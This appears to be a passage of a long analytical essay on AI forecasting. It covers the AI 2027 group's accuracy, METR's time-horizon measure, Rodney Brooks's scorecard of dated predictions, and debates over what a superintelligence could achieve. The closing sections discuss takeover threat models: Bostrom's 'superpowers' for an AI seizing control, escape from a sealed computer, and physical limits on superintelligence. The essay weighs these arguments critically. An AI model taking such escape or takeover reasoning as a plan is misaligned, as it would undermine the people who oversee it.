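| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
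| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, they estimated that progress had been about 65% as fast as they predicted. They had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025, and had published a graph with an error that made their forecast look faster than their model implied. But they were broadly right that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and that programmers would adopt them before other people.

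The 65% depended on a judgement about how to average the predictions. Averaging all 15 equally would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so they were averaged by category instead. In July, after more data had come in, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate to about 75%.

The evidence shifted in November, when METR reported on its 11-week study of how Anthropic uses AI to build AI. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead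 of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate. METR also asked staff who used the strongest internal model how much more productive it made them, and their answers averaged about 12 times. METR's earlier work on programmers gives good reason to discount that number, but the growth in test scores doesn't depend on it.

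The group's dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from new measurements. Another part came from Kokotajlo's decision to require such an AI to manage one-year tasks rather than three-year tasks, because a new model had impressed him. Forecasters should update on new evidence, but a date that can move by a year and a half in one quarter should have wide error bars.

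### Reasoning since 2017

Brooks wrote in MIT Technology Review in 2017 that AGI research "mostly seems stuck on the same issues in reasoning and common sense" that had troubled AI for at least 50 years. That was a fair description at the time, and he gave no date for when it would change. But he offered it as a reason to think AGI was far off, and the part about reasoning is no longer true.

In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that the first version had 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At five seconds a line, reading the first version would take a person nearly three years without sleep.

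In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of something nobody could forecast. They distinguished grind, which is progress that comes from labour and money, from insight, which is progress that needs a new idea. People can predict grind tolerably well. Armstrong and Sotala saw no good way to predict insight, though they thought the hypothesis's age was a slight sign that a solution wasn't close. The solution came fourteen years later. AI may be turning some insight into grind, since a program can produce far more ideas than a mathematician, and Lean can reject faulty proofs without anyone reading them.

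Simon's forecast that a computer would prove an important theorem has come true, though 58 years late on the strictest reading. Computers had helped with notable proofs before then, and in 1996 a program solved an algebra problem that had been open for sixty years.

Common sense is harder to judge, because models can now answer Brooks's questions about Frisbees but still fail at some visual puzzles that most people find easy. Brooks also wanted AGI to be an independent agent that persists from one task to the next, and proving a theorem does not test that.

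### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of progress on longer work. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records their times. It gives the same tasks to a model, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve has this form:

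chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the horizon grew from about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year.

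When METR first published the measure in March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour and the doubling time was about seven months. Extending that curve would have given a horizon of roughly 7 hours by November 2026. Brooks warns against extending exponential curves, and his iPod example shows why, but this extrapolation was too low by a factor of almost four. The comparison is rough because the set of tasks has changed since then.

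A model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds only half the time on tasks of that length. If *k* is 1, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A 50% success rate may be enough for an employer who can cheaply check the work and try again, but one who can't check it may care more about the length of task the model can do 99% of the time.

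The figures are also imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The trend is more reliable than any single estimate, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

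The tasks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says they are self-contained and come with clear instructions. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee or freelancer, rather than for somebody who already knows the project. As Lee points out, people at work often have to decide what needs doing, deal with colleagues who want different things, and produce work that others may not agree is good.

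METR tried some tasks of that kind in its November update, and the models did much worse on them. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, using figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published as much detail. The strongest evidence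 of acceleration comes from Anthropic, while the strongest evidence against acceleration comes from its rivals, so both could be accurate.

### Why laundry was harder than mathematics

Three differences probably explain most of the contrast with robots. One is that robots have no data on touch comparable to the text that language models learned from.

Practice is also much easier for software. A company can run thousands of copies of a program at once and let nearly all of them fail. If a robot takes five minutes to load a dishwasher, 10,000 attempts will take about 35 days of nonstop work, plus the time someone spends putting the dirty plates back. Simulated kitchens help, but only to the extent that simulated plates behave like real ones.

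The other difference is that proofs and programs are easier to check than a robot's work. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. Lean can check a proof, and automatic tests can check a program, in seconds and at almost no cost. Judging whether a robot has tidied a bedroom properly takes longer and is more subjective.

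METR's results on designing tests and marking philosophy, which are hard to check automatically, fit this explanation. So does a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, that AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and don't need many new ideas. The Riemann hypothesis needed new ideas, so ease of verification may matter more than whether a task needs them. On this account, how hard a task is for AI doesn't depend neatly on whether it is intellectual or physical. A lawyer's advice may take years to prove right or wrong, whereas whether a robot has picked up a box can be checked at once.

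### Disagreement about what comes next

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to side with the more cautious forecasters. Epoch AI quotes his earlier view that models were becoming impressive at the rate the optimists predicted, but useful only at the rate the sceptics predicted. He had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within about two years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's sudden success in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

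AI's results in mathematics are a good reason to expect faster progress wherever a computer can check the answer, but they are a weaker guide to progress in AI research. Some parts of that research are easy to score, such as making a program run faster, while others depend on choosing a direction that may not yield anything useful for a year.

Lifland and colleagues expect even faster progress. All of them now think it likely that 2027 will bring an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of this somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting to METR's report. He also thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 no real chance.

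Ege Erdil, who correctly predicted that AI would master mathematics before plumbing, is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published two weeks after changing his mind, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil and Lifland have seen the same test scores, and Epoch AI notes that they disagree less about how fast the scores will rise than about what the scores show. Lifland thinks a program that does well on tests of AI research is close to doing the research, while Erdil thinks the tests leave out more of the job. Part of the ten-year gap between Erdil's date and Patel's may also come from the question, because full automation would have to include physical work such as plumbing.

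## How well have Brooks's own predictions done?

On 1 January 2018, less than four months after his essay on the seven errors, Brooks published a long list of his own predictions, with dates. They covered cars (self-driving, electric and flying), robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He complained that pundits take no responsibility for being right or wrong, and promised to review his list every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95.

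NET 2028 means something will happen no earlier than 2028, and BY 2028 means it will happen by then. NIML, "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which together give a window.

Brooks chose dates by asking how much of the technology already existed, then allowing time for people to adopt it. Electric cars reuse most of what manufacturers have learned in a century of building cars, while a Hyperloop would need new capsules, seals, stations and rescue procedures. He admitted that this method would have failed for IPv6, a larger system of internet addresses that engineers had defined by 1996. He would have expected everyone to be using it by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 most internet traffic still used the old system.

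In his yearly scorecards, Brooks colours a date green if he was accurate, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. The table gives eight examples.

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Brooks's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities by late October 2026 | Accurate, settled early |
| A driverless taxi in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | NET 2032 | Waymo had a similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Looks like it, but not what people expected |
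| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 | Accurate, settled early |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps | NET 2026 | None by January 2026, according to Brooks | Accurate |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 | Accurate |
| A conversational agent with long-term context, in wide use | 2025 | Fluent chatbots, but with too little memory for Brooks | Too optimistic |
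| Venture capitalists want more than "X + Deep Learning" | NET 2021 | Many already did by the end of 2020 | Too pessimistic |
| Two US companies have launched people into orbit | BY 2022 | SpaceX in 2020, Boeing in 2024 | Too optimistic |

The prediction about venture capitalists was the first that Brooks marked as too pessimistic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he says he wrote it while frustrated with investors, and calls this stupid. In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had held up pretty well, but that he had been a little too optimistic overall.

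### Seven predictions settled early

In July 2026 Brooks announced that he would drop the long tables from his yearly reviews. He settled seven predictions whose dates had not yet passed and said 19 were left, including five marked NIML ("not in my lifetime").

Brooks marked six of the seven as right. Two were the predictions about taxis in 50 cities and electric cars. He also predicted that two things would not happen before 2027: a city banning human drivers from a sizeable area, and regular orbital flights for paying customers. The other two were that a robot that helps old people with several physical tasks, and one that carries a package from a van into a house, would not arrive before 2028. The seventh prediction was that tourists would be making short flights into space more than once a week by 2026. He marked it too optimistic because Blue Origin had paused its tourist flights to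 work on landing people on the Moon, and its only rival was still building new craft.

Brooks did not blame this miss on Blue Origin's change of plan. In 2021 he had refused to let other forecasters blame Covid for their misses, arguing that something unexpected always gets in the way, and he held himself to the same rule.

Settling predictions early means scoring a forecast as if it were a result. For some of the seven, that hardly matters. Electric cars, for example, won't go from under a tenth of sales to almost a third within months. The taxi prediction was less certain. Brooks expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten in 2026, and couldn't see it then growing fivefold in 2027. By the end of October 2026 it was already in 15, having tripled in ten months, and needed to grow by a factor of 3.3 to reach 50 by the end of 2027. That still looks very unlikely, but the forecast he used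 to close the question was wrong within about three months.

### How a NET prediction can fail

Brooks's three tables contain 53 dates: 36 NET, 10 BY, six NIML and one without a label. A NET or NIML prediction fails only if the event happens too soon. Brooks would get the same green mark for "no robot butler before 2028" whether the butler arrived in 2029, in 2129 or never.

In the comments under his original post, Brooks told a reader that his only worry was having used too many BY dates. The results suggest he was right to worry. Eight of the ten BY predictions are settled, six as right and two as wrong. Three of the six right ones were about academics or journalists pointing out the limits of deep learning, and one of those was "BY 2017", which he published on the first day of 2018 with the comment that it was already happening. The other five settled predictions were about technology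 itself, and he got three right and two wrong.

The blogger Scott Alexander judged his own five-year forecasts more harshly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023*, he described some of them as "boring cowardly nothing-ever-happens predictions that mostly came true".

It would be unfair to call Brooks cowardly, because in 2018 many people were promising that these things would happen soon. SpaceX was talking about landing cargo on Mars by 2022 when he predicted it would happen no earlier than 2026, and every carmaker's promise of self-driving with a deadline of 2025 or earlier failed his test. People on social media also told him he was far too pessimistic about electric cars, and for a while he thought they might be right. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), he calculated that electric cars would reach 28% of the market in 2025 if sales kept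 growing by 68% a year. He warned that this was a big "if", and the actual share was less than a third of that figure.

His NET dates therefore show that he was better than the promoters at saying what would not happen soon, but not that he can say when things will happen. Brooks himself sometimes seems to treat the dates as estimates of when things will arrive. In July 2026 he wrote that his dates for selling home robots, NET 2030 and NET 2035, were "in real danger" because nobody had demonstrated one in a laboratory, but a delay can't make a NET prediction wrong. If the dates are read as estimates, many of his green marks should be blue.

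Brooks uses a paler blue for NET predictions that came out right but where the event still hadn't happened years later. By 2023 he had used it for his prediction of a motorway lane reserved for driverless cars (NET 2021), which he had earlier called "technically correct". If he used this colour consistently, the scorecard would give a much better idea of how optimistic he was.

### Why probabilities would help

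A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten. Brooks gave no probabilities in his tables, so nobody can check this. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, needs them too:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the probability that the forecaster gave to a prediction, and *o* is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. Suppose three people make the same ten NET predictions, and nine come true:

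- At 60% confidence in each, the score is (9 × 0.4² + 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.18.
- At 90%, it is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.09.
- At 100%, it is (9 × 0² + 1²) ÷ 10 = 0.10.

Each forecaster would get nine greens and one red under Brooks's colours. The one who said 90% would get the better Brier score, because that was the right level of confidence.

In 2018, a reader involved with Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts, asked Brooks whether his dates meant a 50% chance or something else. He answered that he was "100% sure" the NET events would not happen before their dates. If he meant that literally, his prediction about venture capitalists alone shows he was overconfident. He probably didn't, since he told another reader that he was sure to be wrong about many things.

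Even a good Brier score would mean little without other forecasters' scores to compare it with. If everyone else had also thought it 97% likely that driverless taxis would not reach 50 cities before 2028, Brooks would deserve little credit for being sure of it. His list would be far more informative if other people had put probabilities on the same predictions on the same day.

### Brooks as his own judge

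Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would arrive between 2030 and 2040. In 2018, a reader asked how anyone would decide whether a robot hand was dexterous. Brooks called the reader pedantic, joked "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" and never supplied a test.

He was more careful about flying cars. In his 2018 post, he required that a flying car be able to drive anywhere a car can, and that someone in office clothes be able to take it 100 miles after a few hours' training, without a pilot's licence. Companies now use the name for small electric aircraft that can't drive on roads. Brooks doesn't count them, which is fair because he set out his conditions in advance.

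He had not done this for driverless taxis. The 2018 post doesn't mention remote staff, but a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), he rejected Waymo's service in Chandler, Arizona, partly because people monitored the cars remotely. He also said that Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, was not a major city. This was a better reason, because the original prediction specified a "major US city".

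Since January 2025 Brooks has used a category he calls "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived earlier than he predicted but, in his view, are not what people were promised. The main example is Waymo's service in San Francisco, which he acknowledged looked and felt like the taxi he had not expected before 2032. In July 2026 he counted six open predictions about cars with dates from 2031 to 2045, although his table lists seven. He seems to have closed the taxi prediction, and it is hard to see how he could have marked it clearly right.

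Most of Brooks's other taxi predictions would be scored the same under a looser definition. In July he relaxed the test for 50 cities so that Waymo's taxis would count despite their remote staff. That made the prediction easier to prove wrong, and he deserves credit for it. But he didn't relax the NET 2032 prediction, which would then have earned a red mark. His best defence is that the prediction required arbitrary locations, and Waymo often chooses the pick-up point and rarely drops him at his own door.

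Brooks has also made small mistakes in keeping his own records. In January 2026 he said that he had never changed the text or dates of his original predictions. But his date for the first driverless taxi service was NET 2022 in the original post and in the scorecards up to 2021, and had become NET 2021 by 2023. This looks like a copying error. It didn't help him, since he marked the prediction right in 2022, which either date allowed. In July he introduced the weekly space flights as a correct prediction, then said a few paragraphs later that he had been too optimistic.

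Most outside criticism has been informal. In a Hacker News discussion, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one commenter said a credible scorecard belongs on an independent platform such as Metaculus. Another found Brooks too self-congratulatory about Waymo and suspected that nothing the company achieved would ever meet his standard. This commenter had heard that Waymo's cars went more than 100 miles between human interventions. California's figures for 2026 are much closer to that than to the "every few miles" Brooks reported a year after the discussion.

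An independent judge might sometimes have been more lenient than Brooks was. He predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context would be in wide use in "2025", without writing NET or BY. He read this as a deadline and marked himself too optimistic, because chatbots still lacked a proper memory of events. But by 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's earlier conversations, so another judge might have called the prediction correct.

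### What the predictions miss about AI

Brooks's 2018 predictions include no dates for when AI will write software, pass exams or prove theorems. The robotics and AI table is mostly about robots, animal-like minds and what people will say about deep learning. His record therefore doesn't show whether he would have underestimated the abilities that many other forecasters did.

The prediction about the "next big thing" comes closest. Brooks said that he was lucky with the date and had no idea it would be language models. As late as the start of 2023 he thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. Language models are also deep neural networks, so it is debatable whether they are "beyond deep learning", as the prediction requires. A commenter called Yann had objected in 2018 that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, much as heat engines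 outlasted the steam engine. Brooks replied that he only meant the excitement would move on to something new. The prediction was right only in that sense, not in the plain meaning of his words.

Some of his claims outside the tables have done badly. In the 2018 post he wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning separate programs for separate problems. In January 2021 he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and said its random rants would keep it out of any serious product. Less than two years later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which used an improved model from the same family.

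*Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), an admiring Los Angeles Times column about Brooks's sixth scorecard, quotes his warning that another AI winter might be "just around the corner". An AI winter is a period when funding and interest collapse, and almost three years later it hasn't come. The column also says that sceptics felt vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets, but Waymo's taxis have since spread to many more cities. None of these remarks came with a deadline, so Brooks has never had to score them.

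### Predictions for 2026 to 2035

In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions, which he will review every January until 2036. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, makes these claims:

1. Quantum computers: the successful ones will imitate physical systems directly and will mainly help with physics and materials.
2. Self-driving cars: Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will decide whether the technology succeeds in the United States, and how often people have to intervene will determine profitability.
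3. Humanoid robots: their dexterity will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036, and walking ones will stay too dangerous to be near people unless engineers find new types of mechanism.
4. Neural computation: researchers will find several promising alternatives to today's simple artificial neurons, but no clear winner by 2036.
5. Language models: being able to explain which data led to which output will be key to using them well, and companies will compete over ways to keep them under control.

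Brooks's prediction that only Waymo and Zoox will matter in self-driving cars is the easiest to prove wrong. It would be wrong if Tesla or anyone else built a large, lasting driverless service in the United States before 2036. The claim about profitability is harder to test, because a company can lose money for many other reasons.

The prediction about neural computation could also clearly fail. Brooks predicted no winner, and he would be wrong if most leading AI models in 2034 used a new kind of artificial neuron. His prediction of several candidates is very likely to come true, since researchers are always proposing alternatives.

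Whether Brooks is right about quantum computers depends largely on what counts as "successful". He would be wrong if general-purpose quantum machines that work in digital steps became the most useful kind. He doubts this partly because the largest number such a machine had factored by late 2024 was 35 bits long, while the smallest numbers used in practical encryption have 1,024. He estimated that reaching that size could take another 500 years at the same exponential rate, though his own figures give more than 700. A commenter in another Hacker News discussion, *2026 Predictions Scorecard* (2026), objected that the size of the numbers factored won't increase much until engineers have solved error correction. If so, progress could be slow for years and then sudden, and extending a steady curve is the wrong way to predict it.

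"Pathetic" is too vague to test, but someone other than Brooks may be able to judge the claim about safety. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics told Brooks that Agility was helping to write ISO 25785-1, an international safety standard for robots that have to balance. An independent body certifying a walking humanoid under such a standard to work within arm's reach of people would be strong evidence against his claim. Brooks could still reply that the robot used a new type of mechanism, so he should say now what would count as one.

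The prediction about language models is the least likely to fail, because people can argue indefinitely about what is "key" and which uses are "annoying". In January 2026 Brooks cited the web links in Gemini's answers as a sign of progress, but a link to a supporting page doesn't show which training data produced the answer. He can claim success already if he accepts such links as explanations. If he insists on tracing the training data, he would need to show that models without this ability can't be used well.

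## How much could a far more intelligent machine do?

Brooks's charge of magic is about what a superintelligence could do. The predictions he put dates on can't show that, because they are mostly about cars, robots and rockets. People who expect astonishing things from such a machine can still accept that the laws of physics limit it, and argue that human beings are nowhere near that limit.

### How far off are the limits of physics?

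In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that physics permits minds that think tens of thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves, and share what each copy learns.

The speed estimate comes from comparing transistors with brain cells. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. If a computer needed 1,000 switches, one after another, to do the work of one firing, then at a billion switches a second it could do that work a million times a second, or 10,000 times as fast as the neuron. A machine that thought at that speed would do a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

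Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a point about what physics allows and don't claim anyone knows how to program such a mind. The figure also covers only the speed of thinking. If the machine had to wait a month for cells to grow in a dish, it could do more than 800 years' worth of human thinking before it saw the result.

They add that a superintelligence might need only a small advantage, citing the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were no bigger than those of the people they conquered. The example shows that a lead in technology and planning can decide a conflict, but it doesn't fit a claim about intelligence well, because neither side was more intelligent. The Spaniards also had many thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large share of their opponents.

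The book includes a story in which a superintelligence takes its technology as far as physics allows. It builds artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, boils the oceans to cool its machinery and uses the stars for fuel. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that each of these technologies is speculative. They are more confident that a superintelligence would get close to the physical limits than they are about how.

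This answers part of Brooks's complaint by giving a limit, but the limit is very loose. As with the gold made at CERN, we can know that something is physically possible without knowing what it would cost, or how long even a brilliant machine would take to work out how to do it.

### The chimpanzee in the tree

In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (2025), Scott Alexander illustrates the argument with a chimpanzee that has climbed a tree and feels sure no human can reach it. The chimp could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. People who say a superintelligence couldn't escape from a sealed computer may be making the same mistake.

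Alexander also gives the sceptics' reply, which is that the leap from chimps to humans may have been a one-off, because humans can imagine far more than they can build. We can't build starships, but we tell stories about them, and we would recognise one if a cleverer being built it. On this view, a superintelligence would do many things that people can't, but few that they couldn't have imagined.

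The chimp is right that no human, however clever, can jump ten metres into a tree. Its mistake is to treat a limit on the methods it knows as a limit on what anyone can do. People make this mistake too, but we can't tell how often from this story or from Yudkowsky's story about the air conditioner.

### Where is this photograph from?

Alexander thought he had found evidence in GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a Google Street View picture was taken. In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper showed o3, then OpenAI's latest model, a nondescript photograph of a beach. It correctly identified the place as Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Some people suspected that o3 had used location data hidden in the file or information about where Piper lived.

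Alexander tried to rule out such explanations. He used one picture from Street View and four old photographs of his own that were not online. He took screenshots of them and re-saved these to remove hidden data, then flipped them left to right to make them harder to match. Only one picture came from within a thousand miles of where he was. He also gave o3 the long, elaborate prompt that Piper had developed for the task.

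| Picture | Where it was | o3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A flat, featureless plain | Near Amistad, on the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, then a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Kala Pattar, near Gorak Shep in Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A student's room, about 2005 | Sonoma State University, California | Perhaps Ohio State University, between 2000 and 2007 |
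| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in northern Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong in fourth place |

When Alexander said that the river picture dated from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong to first place among its guesses, but the spot it chose was over a thousand miles off. It did worse with a picture of his whole house, which it placed in Minnesota instead of Michigan, than with one of an empty plain.

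Other people's results varied widely. *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* includes a reader's test with ten photographs. o3 placed four of them within about 3 km but was more than 3,000 km out on three others, and it mistook central Illinois for Japan. The reader noticed that o3 did best with tourist destinations, which people photograph often. That fits Alexander's results, since Gorak Shep gets far more visitors than a suburban street in Michigan.

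One reader objected that anybody shown a flag among rocks would first guess the area around Everest. Alexander then tried two other mountains. o3 recognised Mount Fuji, but it failed to identify Mount Olympus from a close-up and needed three guesses when he showed it the full photograph.

Some people are also extremely good at this. In one video, Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr champion, names the country from a picture showing only blue sky. But fans choose his best moments for such clips, and he attributes at least one of those guesses to luck. Another skilled player, Sam Patterson, lost narrowly to o3, and a few people who tried the same pictures beat o3. So o3 may have been near the top of the human range, a level most people had never seen.

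o3 was good at working out where pictures were taken, but the prompt turned out not to help. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke tested o3 on 200 pictures, once with Piper's prompt and once with a plain one. Half of the guesses were within 83 km of the right place with the plain prompt, and within 102 km with Piper's. People had seen o3 succeed with Piper's prompt and credited the prompt. Nobody seems to have checked this for a year, although the test took Goedecke only about six hours and $15.

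Goedecke also found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than o3, typically missed by about 160 km. His pictures were publicly available, so any of the three models may have seen some of them in training.

The episode is good evidence that users can overlook what a machine can do. o3 had been public for two weeks before anyone noticed this skill, and most people had assumed that the pictures didn't contain enough information. But it is poor evidence that machines will do things people can't conceive of, because as far as anyone can tell, o3 used plants, sky, soil and rock, as a person would. It failed where the picture held too little information, as with the lawn, since no amount of intelligence can tell apart two lawns that look the same in a photograph.

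Alexander felt calmer once he saw that the clues were familiar, but then he wondered whether any feat seems ordinary after someone explains it. That worry is fair, and it is a reason not to judge a machine's ability by how much it astonishes us. Someone who had watched Rainbolt would have been less surprised by o3, even though o3 would have been just as good.

### Would more intelligence bring more power?

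A forum post, *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, argues similarly from human feats. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender using only a telephone. Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in detail after twenty minutes in a helicopter. If people can do these things, the post suggests, we should expect much stranger things from a superintelligence.

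Commenters pointed out that the feats are less magical than they seem. Guzmán's brother ran the business, and associates brought suitcases of cash into the prison for bribes. Robbers surrounded by police may have good reason to surrender anyway, and a camera could have recorded what Wiltshire drew. One commenter offered a stronger version of the argument, imagining a single machine that has all of these skills and can run as many copies of itself as its computers allow, a combination no human has ever had.

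Greater skill doesn't necessarily bring greater power, however. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for a group reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, quotes an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom, a philosopher, had argued that a fairly small improvement in brains gave humans their enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that the much larger growth in brains before humans had brought no such power. Bostrom compares the relation of a superintelligence to a person with that of a person to a mouse. Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant is far more intelligent than a mouse but doesn't control mice.

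Humans may have crossed a threshold that elephants did not. One member of the reading group suggested that it was the ability to build up knowledge over generations. People 20,000 years ago had roughly our intelligence but no writing, farms or engines. Another member answered that even Stone Age humans had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

If accumulated knowledge explains most of human power, a lone genius would be weaker than Bostrom's comparison suggests. But AI would not have to start from nothing. Models already learn from much of what people have written, and copies of a program can exchange what they find far faster than people can teach each other. Davis is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but his elephant example doesn't show how much power it would bring to AI.

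Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, persuasion and technological research. He counts an AI as having one only if its skill substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Beating the best individual, as o3 nearly did at GeoGuessr, would fall far short of that standard.

### What slows a genius down?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the obstacles in more detail in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, and lists five things that would still limit them: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

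The cost of waiting for the outside world is easy to calculate. Suppose *p* is the share of a project that people spend thinking, and a machine thinks *s* times as fast. The project as a whole then speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If a new drug takes ten years, four of them spent thinking and six waiting for experiments and trials, *p* is 0.4. A machine that thinks 10,000 times as fast would cut the ten years to just over six, a speed-up of less than 1.7. Infinitely fast thinking would barely shorten this further, because the six years of waiting would remain.

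To do much better, the machine would have to reduce the waiting, and Amodei thinks it often could. He notes that many clinical trials take so long because the drugs barely work. By the usual statistical rule, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only a quarter as many patients. A smarter researcher could also choose more informative experiments and run many at once. Amodei therefore expects AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. His company would benefit if people believed this, but his forecast is far more modest than predicting that a machine will transform the world in an afternoon.

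Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Amodei mainly over how far intelligence can replace data and experiments. Both sides could cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It can predict in minutes a shape that might take a laboratory months to measure, but it learned from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had measured over several decades. A more intelligent program might have needed fewer, though nobody knows how many fewer.

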